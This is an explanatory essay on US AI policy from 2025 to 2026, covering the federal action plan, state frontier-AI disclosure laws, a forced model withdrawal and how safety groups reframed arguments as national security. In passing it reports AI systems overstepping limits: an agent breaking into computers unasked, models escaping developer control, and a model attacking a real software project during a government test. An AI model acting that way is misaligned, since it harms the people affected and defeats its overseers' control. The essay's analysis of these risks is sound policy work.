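The White House argued that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Free-market groups liked this approach. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* calls the plan an important blueprint. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* summarizes the debate over deregulation. Supporters think cutting burdensome rules and avoiding a patchwork of state laws would make the United States more competitive. Opponents think leaving key areas unregulated is dangerous and that states should be free to experiment.

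The objection that rules would be premature is serious, because AI changes so fast that a law can easily require the wrong thing. A law written in 2023 might have required companies to test whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but not whether an agent breaks into other people's computers without being asked. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" because lawmakers who act early may lock in policies that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed.

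But this argument applies much more strongly to detailed technical rules than to disclosure, which gives lawmakers the evidence they lack. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) accepts the point about speed and concludes that mandated transparency is "the right starting point".

The strength of the objection that rules would slow American companies also depends on the rule. Publishing a safety document costs a frontier developer very little compared with training a model, but a compulsory two-month test could make it lose its lead over a competitor. California's disclosure law has applied to the leading developers since January 2026, and they have released new models rapidly all year, so it would be hard to show that the law has slowed them.

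### Withholding money from states

The White House was also worried about state rules. It wanted to keep federal AI money away from states whose "burdensome AI regulations" would waste it, while leaving every state free to adopt "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan doesn't define "burdensome" or "prudent".

The plan recommends that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, work with agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. It also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, evaluate whether state AI laws interfere with its work.

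Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, found this mild enough to list among the plan's ten highlights. He found almost no significant federal AI funding for states, so the federal government would have to offer them new money before it could threaten to withhold it. He also doubted that the FCC's authority over telecommunications could override many state AI laws. Any broad attempt would probably have to go through public comment and then survive lawsuits from the states. He thought it sensible to discourage state rules that would undermine a federal grant, such as a law that prevented hospitals from using an AI system the federal government had paid for.

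Other safety groups were more concerned. ARI called the clause "a moratorium-style proposal" and said it opposed such proposals without adequate federal safeguards. It said the clause denied AI funds to states with AI regulations, which overstates it, since the White House made an exception for prudent laws. The Center for AI Safety acknowledged that the clause was less strict than the moratorium the Senate had rejected 99 to 1. But it warned that the meaning of "burdensome" depends on whom you ask, "particularly if you ask frontier AI companies". It also noted that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, shared the Democrats' concern about state rules being stifled.

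Cara Labrador of IAPS agreed that avoiding conflicting state laws is a legitimate goal. She wanted Congress to follow any limits on states with a federal law that would raise awareness of dangerous capabilities, encourage companies to put security first, and guard against theft and sabotage. She thought the federal government should not punish states for filling a gap it had left, especially by cutting money for programs unrelated to AI.

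Mowshowitz would have been pleased if officials targeted laws on algorithmic discrimination or obstacles to building data centers, but worried if they targeted bills such as New York's RAISE Act, which deals with severe risks. Trump's speech at the plan's launch made him suspect the latter. The president called for "a single federal standard" and said "you can't have one state holding you up". Mowshowitz observed that people who ask for a single standard often want one that requires nothing.

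Bullock read the text correctly, and the others were right about where the policy was heading. That same week, according to Transformer, Governor Gavin Newsom signaled that California would resist if it lost federal money because of its AI laws.

### The December 2025 order and the March 2026 framework

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump wanted a single standard instead of "50 discordant State ones".

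The administration also used the order to try to get around both of Bullock's objections. For money to withhold, it turned to a federal broadband program, as Senator Cruz had done that summer. It told the Commerce Department to deny some of the program's remaining funds to states with onerous AI laws. Those funds pay for internet connections, so this is close to what Labrador had feared. The administration also told the FCC to consider adopting a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

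A president can't repeal a state law, though. Federal law displaces state law when the two conflict, but only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can make that federal law. Congress has passed no safety law for frontier models, so the Justice Department has to base its lawsuits on other grounds, such as the constitutional limits on how far a state may burden trade with other states. Those cases could take years.

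This is why the administration also went to Congress. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called for a national AI policy to replace burdensome state laws. Congress had not passed such a policy by early December. The stalled Great American AI Act came closer to Labrador's bargain because it combined limits on state laws with mandatory audits for frontier developers.

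### What California, New York and Illinois require

On 9 July 2025, two weeks before the White House published its plan, California State Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that would make SB 53 a disclosure law for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Governor Newsom signed the bill that September.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law partly addresses Delaney's concern about internal models by requiring developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use.

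The final law was weaker than its supporters had hoped. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who came across alarming test results might not qualify.

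New York followed on 19 December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted. The legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban that goes further than anything in SB 53. Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March she signed a rewritten version that follows California's law and omits the ban. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the final act places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers".

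Illinois added a new requirement that developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the law protects whistleblowers and creates confidential channels for their reports.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
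|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Power to block a release in advance | No | No | No |

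In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. New York is preparing to enforce its own law. In November, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that a state office had opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January.

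These laws mostly hold companies to promises they wrote themselves. One developer might promise never to release a model that can attack a power grid, and another might promise only to "consider" such risks. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the Illinois audits will check whether companies comply with their own standards. Audits make a company's statements more believable but don't raise its standards, so an auditor could approve both developers.

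The Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that causes mass harm by escaping its developer's control, a subject the White House avoided.

The three laws also weaken the complaint about a patchwork of state rules. Levi and colleagues still use that word, and there are real differences, such as the Illinois audits. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, since the leading developers operate in all three states. A company that meets the strictest version of each duty can use the same procedures in all of them. By resisting a federal disclosure law, the administration has in effect let three states with Democratic governors set the national rules.

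### Voluntary access and a forced withdrawal

The Mythos announcement changed the debate in Washington. In a statement on 5 May 2026, which Hardin published, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued that the model could have "wreaked havoc on the internet" and that only Anthropic's decision against a broad release had prevented this. FLI also welcomed a proposal for federal AI legislation from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

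The claim about havoc may be too strong. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. FLI's point about who made the decision holds either way, because Anthropic's managers decided how much danger was too much and the law gave nobody else a clear role.

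Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called Trump's 2 June order on voluntary access before release "an important step in the right direction" in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026). But he argued that voluntary frameworks are not enough. He wanted a compulsory review of the most powerful systems, with authority to block any that are dangerous, which would be a form of licensing.

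FLI's May statement had compared such reviews with those in aviation, medicine and nuclear power. The comparison supports the idea that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product. It is less helpful for working out how to review AI, because regulators of aircraft and drugs have spent decades developing trusted tests, while researchers still disagree about what many AI tests measure. A reviewer could start with abilities that are easier to test, such as breaking into a simulated company network.

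The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but within two weeks the government had blocked a model. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

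If so, it is a poor version of licensing. Congress wrote the export control laws to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals, not to decide which AI models are safe enough for the public. Developers have no published standard to check their models against beforehand, and the White House doesn't plan to publish even its framework for voluntary testing. Companies that dislike regulation should probably prefer a law like the one FLI wants, provided it set clear criteria and a deadline for the government's answer.

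### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported in October that the task force responsible for AI policy had adopted its charter. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

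The accord contained four commitments and no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

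The controls should monitor models' alignment and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They address AI that acts against its operators' wishes more directly than anything in the plan does. They came less than five months after OpenAI admitted losing control of some of its models.

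The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and still keep its promise. The companies also choose their own auditors, who have a reason to be lenient if they want to keep a client. Financial auditing has the same problem, but there the law at least sets standards and punishes fraud.

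Still, the accord could bring outside auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires them. The developers among the signers will eventually need audits to comply with Illinois's requirement anyway, so most of them have a practical reason to start now.

### If another company built a model like Mythos

Today, another American company that built such a model would have more obligations than in July 2025. In California it would have to publish a safety report and follow its own framework. If it released the model when the framework ruled that out, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. A release that the framework allowed would not violate that commitment. Employees who assess risks could report their concerns, but no state official could use SB 53 to stop the release.

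The company could choose whether to show the model to the federal government a month early. If it had signed the accord, its safety team and auditor could object, but the published commitments give neither a veto. The strongest check would be the Commerce Department, which might force the company to withdraw the model, as it did in June with Anthropic's Fable 5, three days after general release. Three days may be soon enough for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but the order would come too late if the company had published the weights. The White House has also exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary testing.

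## Whether safety groups turned to national-security arguments to stay relevant

Some observers suspect that AI safety groups switched to national-security arguments after Trump's election to keep their influence, and they are roughly half right. Several groups did change how they spoke to the government, but others had worked on security for years, and most of those that changed their language went on asking for similar things. Groups that want the government to restrain AI have an obvious reason to talk about security. Export control law lets the Commerce Department act in the name of national security, which is why it could force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

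The suspicion combines four claims: that the groups used to argue mainly about the risks of accidents and extinction, that their language changed after the November 2024 election, that they changed it to keep their influence, and that the new language changed what they asked for.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study comparing safety groups' wording before and after the election. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) comes closest. It analyzed all the public comments on the future plan and found that close to 94 percent of civil society groups focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41 percent of Big Tech submissions favored faster development. But it covers one consultation, after the election, and reports figures for civil society as a whole. The rest of the evidence is a few dozen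 pages of the groups' own writing and some accounts by people who know them.

### What the groups argued before the election

The first claim is mostly true of the oldest groups. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces the field to worries in the mid-2000s about keeping a future AGI or superintelligence beneficial and under control. Later researchers wrote about accidents in ordinary machine learning systems and treated protection against attackers as a separate but related subject.

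The best-known public statements from 2023 fit this history. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a six-month halt on AI training. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". MIRI still quotes the statement, which mentions pandemics and nuclear war only as dangers of similar importance.

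The claim is wrong about several other groups that judged the plan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Institute for Security and Technology came to AI from security, and the Johns Hopkins center came to it from work on epidemics and bioterrorism. IAPS published its report on tracking AI chips in 2024. Even CAIS had worked on weapons risks before the election. In March 2024, CAIS and the company Scale AI released a test of whether a model knows things that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) cites the test in a footnote to its submission.

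The government had also been thinking about AI in terms of national security. President Biden's 2023 executive order defined the models it covered partly by whether they could help people make biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or could themselves evade human control. His national security memorandum, issued in October 2024, less than two weeks before the election, gave the National Security Agency and the Energy Department roles in testing models.

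People with ties to the safety movement helped bring this about. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how officials with links to CSET worked on the October 2022 limits on chip sales to China. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford and later ran RAND, a think tank with close ties to the military. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded both CSET and RAND, and the article discloses that it is also Transformer's main funder. In December 2024, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which Matheny coauthored, proposed an intelligence and defense agenda for AI that "goes far beyond" checking the safety of companies' products. The paper came out a month after the election, but Matheny had been making such arguments for years.

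### How the wording changed

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the clearest example of a change. In 2023 it asked for a pause for everyone's sake. In its submission of 14 March 2025, FLI put its proposed moratorium under a heading about protecting the presidency from an "out-of-control AI or rival authority". It warned of "existential challenges to the presidency" and argued that human control of AI was critical for "maintaining US national security dominance".

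FLI appealed to the Trump White House on more than security. It also asked officials to consult the White House Faith Office about AI, guard against anti-religious bias in AI systems, and promote models without ideological agendas. Jason Van Beek, who wrote the submission, had spent 20 years advising John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate. FLI seems to have tied its requests to as many of the Trump advisers' concerns as it could.

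The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spoke differently to the public. That same month, in its newsletter *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan*, which had more than 44,000 readers, FLI promoted an essay by its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, on why "we must close the gates to AGI". It also announced funding for people who make YouTube and TikTok videos about subjects such as loss of control.

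ARI changed its wording between two documents it sent to the Trump administration. In March 2025 it asked the White House to "maintain and strengthen" the Biden-era framework for screening DNA orders. Trump ordered a replacement in May. In ARI's July recommendations, Weathers wrote that the Biden framework had "permitted dangerous gaps" and that Trump's order "puts America First". He now described outside audits of DNA suppliers as "market-driven" assessments that fit "American free-market principles".

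These phrases are weak evidence of what ARI believed, because its requests became more demanding in the meantime and by July amounted to a substantial new regulatory program. ARI wanted private testers to place mock orders for dangerous sequences, and it wanted Congress to support extending screening to buyers without federal money. It also wanted manufacturers of benchtop DNA synthesizers to build in security measures by October 2026 if they hoped to sell to federally funded researchers.

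MIRI allows the fairest comparison because it wrote to politicians both before and after the election. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) answered a bipartisan group of senators who had proposed rules against extreme risks from AI. MIRI urged them to consider not only misuse but also the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, which could be catastrophic even when well-meaning people use them. Six months before Trump won, the senators were the ones talking about security, and MIRI was trying to broaden the discussion.

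In its 2025 submission, MIRI still told the White House that AI threatens humanity's existence, but added that its advice would be good policy "regardless of one's assessment of extinction risk". This was a small concession to readers who find extinction far-fetched, but MIRI kept its own view. Two months later, Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote in MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the default path has "a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction".

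The evidence about IAPS and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is weaker. Six of the eleven IAPS staff members who commented on the plan in July 2025 were on the Frontier Security team, and two people described uncontrolled AI as a possible "shared competitor" of the United States and China. At LawAI, Bullock wrote of theft "by China or other geopolitical rivals" and of keeping America's lead. But a team's name and one month's commentary can't show that anyone's language had changed. Bullock's point about theft also comes from "Situational Awareness", an essay the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024, while Biden was president.

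### "Superintelligence Strategy"

CAIS is the hardest group to assess. In March 2025 its director, Dan Hendrycks, published a paper with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI. Both coauthors had already made national-security arguments about AI. According to Transformer, Schmidt had chaired a national commission that called for much more military spending on AI. Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement just after Trump's inauguration, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

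*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI could upset the balance of power between great powers and help individuals cause catastrophes through hacking or engineered viruses. Its executive summary, which appears in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, calls superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security" and says that voluntary pauses by companies can't end the race for military dominance. The paper proposes a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

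"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that if an American company came close to building superintelligence, the Chinese government would fear that the United States was about to gain an advantage it could never overcome, and would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking the data center. The American government would do the same to a Chinese project. If both governments expect this, neither has much to gain from rushing ahead. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

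The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, CAIS's lobbying arm, built its advice to the White House on this paper. *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* lists compulsory location checks for advanced chips, offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals, and "guaranteed drone and robotics supply chains". It also suggests that the AI Safety Institute might concentrate on enforcing export controls. These proposals differ greatly from CAIS's one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the drones in particular have no obvious connection with preventing extinction.

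Still, the paper keeps more of the old concern than its vocabulary suggests. A threat to sabotage any project that nears superintelligence is meant to stop governments from building it, as a moratorium is. CAIS criticized the White House's race narrative in July 2025, so it had evidently not accepted the idea that America should simply go as fast as possible.

### Institutes without "safety" in their names

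Governments were also changing their vocabulary. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that people use "safety" when something might be faulty, such as an aircraft, and "security" when someone might attack. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. The British institute said it would concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and leave out bias and free speech.

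A week later, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) said that innovation, national security and competition were driving the White House's thinking on AI. In June, the Commerce Department had turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI. A year after that, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its industry consortium and said the change would help it carry out Trump's action plan (The National, 2026).

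The Commerce Department chose "Standards and Innovation" for the American institute's new name, which suggests a focus other than security. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". OpenAI had suggested turning the institute into a single "front door" to the government for AI companies, according to Carvão and colleagues, and CAISI's role as the industry's main point of contact closely resembles that proposal. Safety groups that had hoped to save the institute by calling its work "security" may have misjudged what the administration wanted to hear.

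### Why the wording changed

A wish for influence plausibly motivated safety groups to use national-security arguments, and there is some direct evidence for this. When Tech Brew asked safety groups about the new political climate in February 2025, some described the need for safety in terms that its article, *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025), called "amenable to stated Trump administration goals". Varun Krovi of the CAIS Action Fund said that export controls and domestic chip production would improve AI safety and fit the administration's commitment to innovation. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute spoke of a "strategic advantage over China" as well as catastrophic risks.

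In early 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht described in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* a growing consensus that safety advocates should be "learning to speak Republican", perhaps by relabeling AI safety as AI security. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference* gives a first-hand example of such outreach. The speaker reports having tried to "meet them where they are" and asks for advice on reaching conservatives, especially those in power.

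The election was not the only cause. According to Leicht, safety advocates were already tailoring their arguments in 2023, talking to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in Big Tech. After the election, they had many more conservatives to convince. Industry lobbyists had also begun to weaken support for the older arguments before Trump won. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes a press report that lawmakers were backing off their more worried statements after companies told them strict safety rules would help China.

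The evidence about AI had changed too. DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, which made competition with China harder to dismiss. ARI thought models would probably be able to design devastating cyberattacks or deadly pathogens within a few years, and called these the "most plausible catastrophic risks" of the next four years. A group that believed this would have written about terrorists and hackers whoever was president. Anthropic's Mythos later showed that the worry about hacking, at least, was reasonable.

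Finally, the White House had asked how to sustain America's "global AI dominance", so a good submission had to address that question. Even METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), from a research group that tests frontier models, introduces the group's subject as catastrophic risks to "public safety and national security". According to Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, people in Washington know that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". FLI and ARI probably chose their more extravagant phrases mainly to gain influence, but the desire for influence was one of several reasons for the general shift toward discussing weapons and cyberattacks.

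### Translation, selection and conversion

A safety group that starts making national-security arguments may be doing one of three things. For example, a group that wants every advanced AI system to have an off-switch could keep that request and argue that the switch would protect the president (translation). It could drop the request because this White House would never agree to it, and ask for research on AI control instead (selection). Or it could come to believe that a Chinese lead is more dangerous than an AI nobody can switch off (conversion).

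Critics who accuse the groups of selling out usually mean selection or conversion. Most of the documents show translation.

| Group | Main argument to the government in 2025 | What happened to its requests | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Protecting the presidency, faith and workers | As drastic as in 2023, or more so | Translation |
| ControlAI | Security and extinction together | Licensing and a ban on superintelligence | Translation, very light |
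| MIRI | Existential risk, with advice for doubters too | Limits on dangerous AI, coordination with China | Almost no change |
| ARI | Terrorists, spies and American strength | Demanding on DNA, milder on AI developers | Translation on DNA; possibly selection elsewhere |
| IAPS | Security risks on the way to AGI | Mostly things agencies could do themselves | Possibly selection |
| CAIS | Deterrence, nonproliferation, competitiveness | More on chips and defense, less on testing | Selection, and perhaps some conversion |
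| LawAI | Theft by rivals and America's lead | A commentary, with few requests of its own | Too little evidence |
| NTI, IST, Johns Hopkins | Weapons, pathogens and attackers | Continued earlier work | No change |

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, went furthest in combining safety and national-security language. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) proposed a "US AI Security Institute", a name that might appeal to Republicans. The institute would license the training of any model above 10^25 computing operations and prohibit AI that surpasses people at general tasks. ControlAI also wanted Trump to negotiate an international AI agreement, which it called "the biggest deal in human history", with other countries paying "their fair share". But it also wrote that "we will all be dead" if companies rushed ahead, and compared AGI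 to a doomsday machine.

The strongest evidence of selection concerns CAIS. In 2024 its Action Fund co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The summary of its 2025 submission mentions stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers but no compulsory tests. Even this omission may not have been a response to Trump's election, because Governor Newsom, a Democrat, had vetoed the bill before then. A group could reasonably have concluded that compulsory testing had no chance with either party.

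Conversion is the hardest to detect, because a person who sincerely fears China and one who only claims to will write the same submission. For example, in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that if the government puts winning the race first, "the least we can do" is try to win it. The "if" suggests that he was only arguing from the government's premises. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was a bizarre claim and an example of a "surprisingly common mistake from the AI safety community". Many readers will not notice the "if", and someone who argues from a premise often enough may stop questioning it.

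The groups' public actions are the best evidence against a general turn to national-security arguments. On 22 October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) listed Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former aide, among the signatories. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, which linked the statement to CAIS's own 2023 statement on extinction. MIRI also kept calling for a halt.

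FLI revived the idea of halting AI development with help from people close to Trump's movement, which was an odd way to court the White House. Three months earlier, Frazier had concluded from the warm reception of the action plan that any such notion was "definitively off the table". Bannon's signature also suggests that a group can reach conservatives without talking about China.

Some groups were turning away from Washington insiders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes social media videos as a change of strategy for a movement whose donors had spent a decade trying to persuade elite institutions. All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. ControlAI was also seeking influence this way, but it was paying YouTubers to warn of extinction, so it had not given up its old argument.

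### Whether the security argument works

Defenders of the national-security arguments can point to results. Nearly all the safety measures in the action plan have a security purpose, including tests for weapons risks and location checks on chips. The November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA includes independent testing of suppliers, mock attacks and penalties for whole institutions, all of which ARI had asked for in its "America First" document.

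But these results don't show that the wording made the difference. Trump had already ordered verifiable screening with enforcement two months before ARI wrote to praise the idea. FLI used more presidential language than anyone else to argue for its moratorium and got nothing. This fits Leicht's warning that people "aren't that stupid" and that lawmakers will notice if a well-known safety advocate returns to Congress as a security expert with the same requests. Leicht thinks a new name is useful only if the agenda changes too, and asked which of their 2023 recommendations safety advocates were willing to give up.

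Leicht is right about requests that this administration opposes, but a group doesn't need to give anything up where its aims already overlap with the administration's. DNA screening is useful against both terrorists and an AI that tries to order a pathogen, so a group can truthfully make a security argument for it to officials who aren't persuaded by the AI risk. A security argument is much less helpful in arguing for a limit on AI developers, because officials who think speed is essential to national security can cite security as a reason to oppose the limit.

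The events of 2026 fit this pattern. After Mythos, the administration became interested in testing because it was worried about a model's hacking ability, which is roughly what advocates of the security argument had hoped for. But Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) found that the resulting policy was "squarely focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than broader AI safety concerns".

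### The costs of talking about security

Critics have two main worries: that security language feeds an arms race, and that it hides the danger of losing control.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht discusses the arms race and challenges the assumption that national-security agencies will inevitably take charge of advanced AI. In March 2025 there was little sign of this in the United States or China, and Leicht suspected that some people predicted it because they wanted it. AI companies could use close government ties to keep out competitors, defense contractors could win business, and safety advocates could hope that Republicans would accept rules for a strategic weapon that they would reject for a commercial product. If enough people repeat the prediction, officials start to prepare for it and it comes true.

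Leicht thinks this would be hard to reverse. Once AI is a security matter, the government can keep its decisions secret and tell outside experts that they don't know enough to object. Competition between companies can also become competition between armies, which have stronger reasons to cut corners. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that weak military standards could spread to civilian systems.

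Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On their view, the threat of sabotage comes from the situation itself, and a published strategy can only make that situation more stable.

Who is right depends on what the two governments already believe. If both expect superintelligence soon and think it will decide the balance of power, Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the governments will behave like rivals whatever anyone writes. If they don't, an influential paper could give them the idea. In 2025 the evidence supported Leicht. According to Transformer, the main Chinese blueprint for AI didn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction". By late 2026 it was much harder to claim that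 governments hadn't noticed, so the paper's language could do less additional harm.

Safety groups are also far from the main promoters of the race story. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission to the White House, in support of everything from data centers to looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because it turns ordinary policy choices into questions of national survival. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, Brakel, writing as FLI's policy director, similarly accused companies of treating any government action as a surrender to China. FLI's own submission mentioned "maintaining global dominance", which weakens his criticism.

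A safety group that tells officials AI is a contest with China makes its proposals sound patriotic, but it also reinforces the premise of companies that want no rules and have far more lobbyists. A reader of Leicht's first essay pointed out that scientists who wanted to ban nuclear tests in the 1950s faced a similar problem, because they had to support the nuclear deterrent before politicians would listen.

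Another worry is that focusing only on misuse neglects the risk of losing control of AI. The Center for AI Policy compared this to checking who is flying an airplane but not whether the airplane is safe. An official who hears only about terrorists and Chinese spies will want tests for weapons knowledge and better data center security, but will have no reason to ask for a test of whether a model deceives its developer. The action plan doesn't include such a test.

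Security language can still cover loss of control, though. FLI told the White House that an AI could take power from the president, and the IAPS researchers called uncontrolled AI a competitor of both superpowers. Both treat the AI itself as the adversary and loss of control as a kind of attack. The British institute, which has had "Security" in its name since February 2025, still investigates what AI does on its own. In October 2026, it reported on a model that attacked a real software project during a test.
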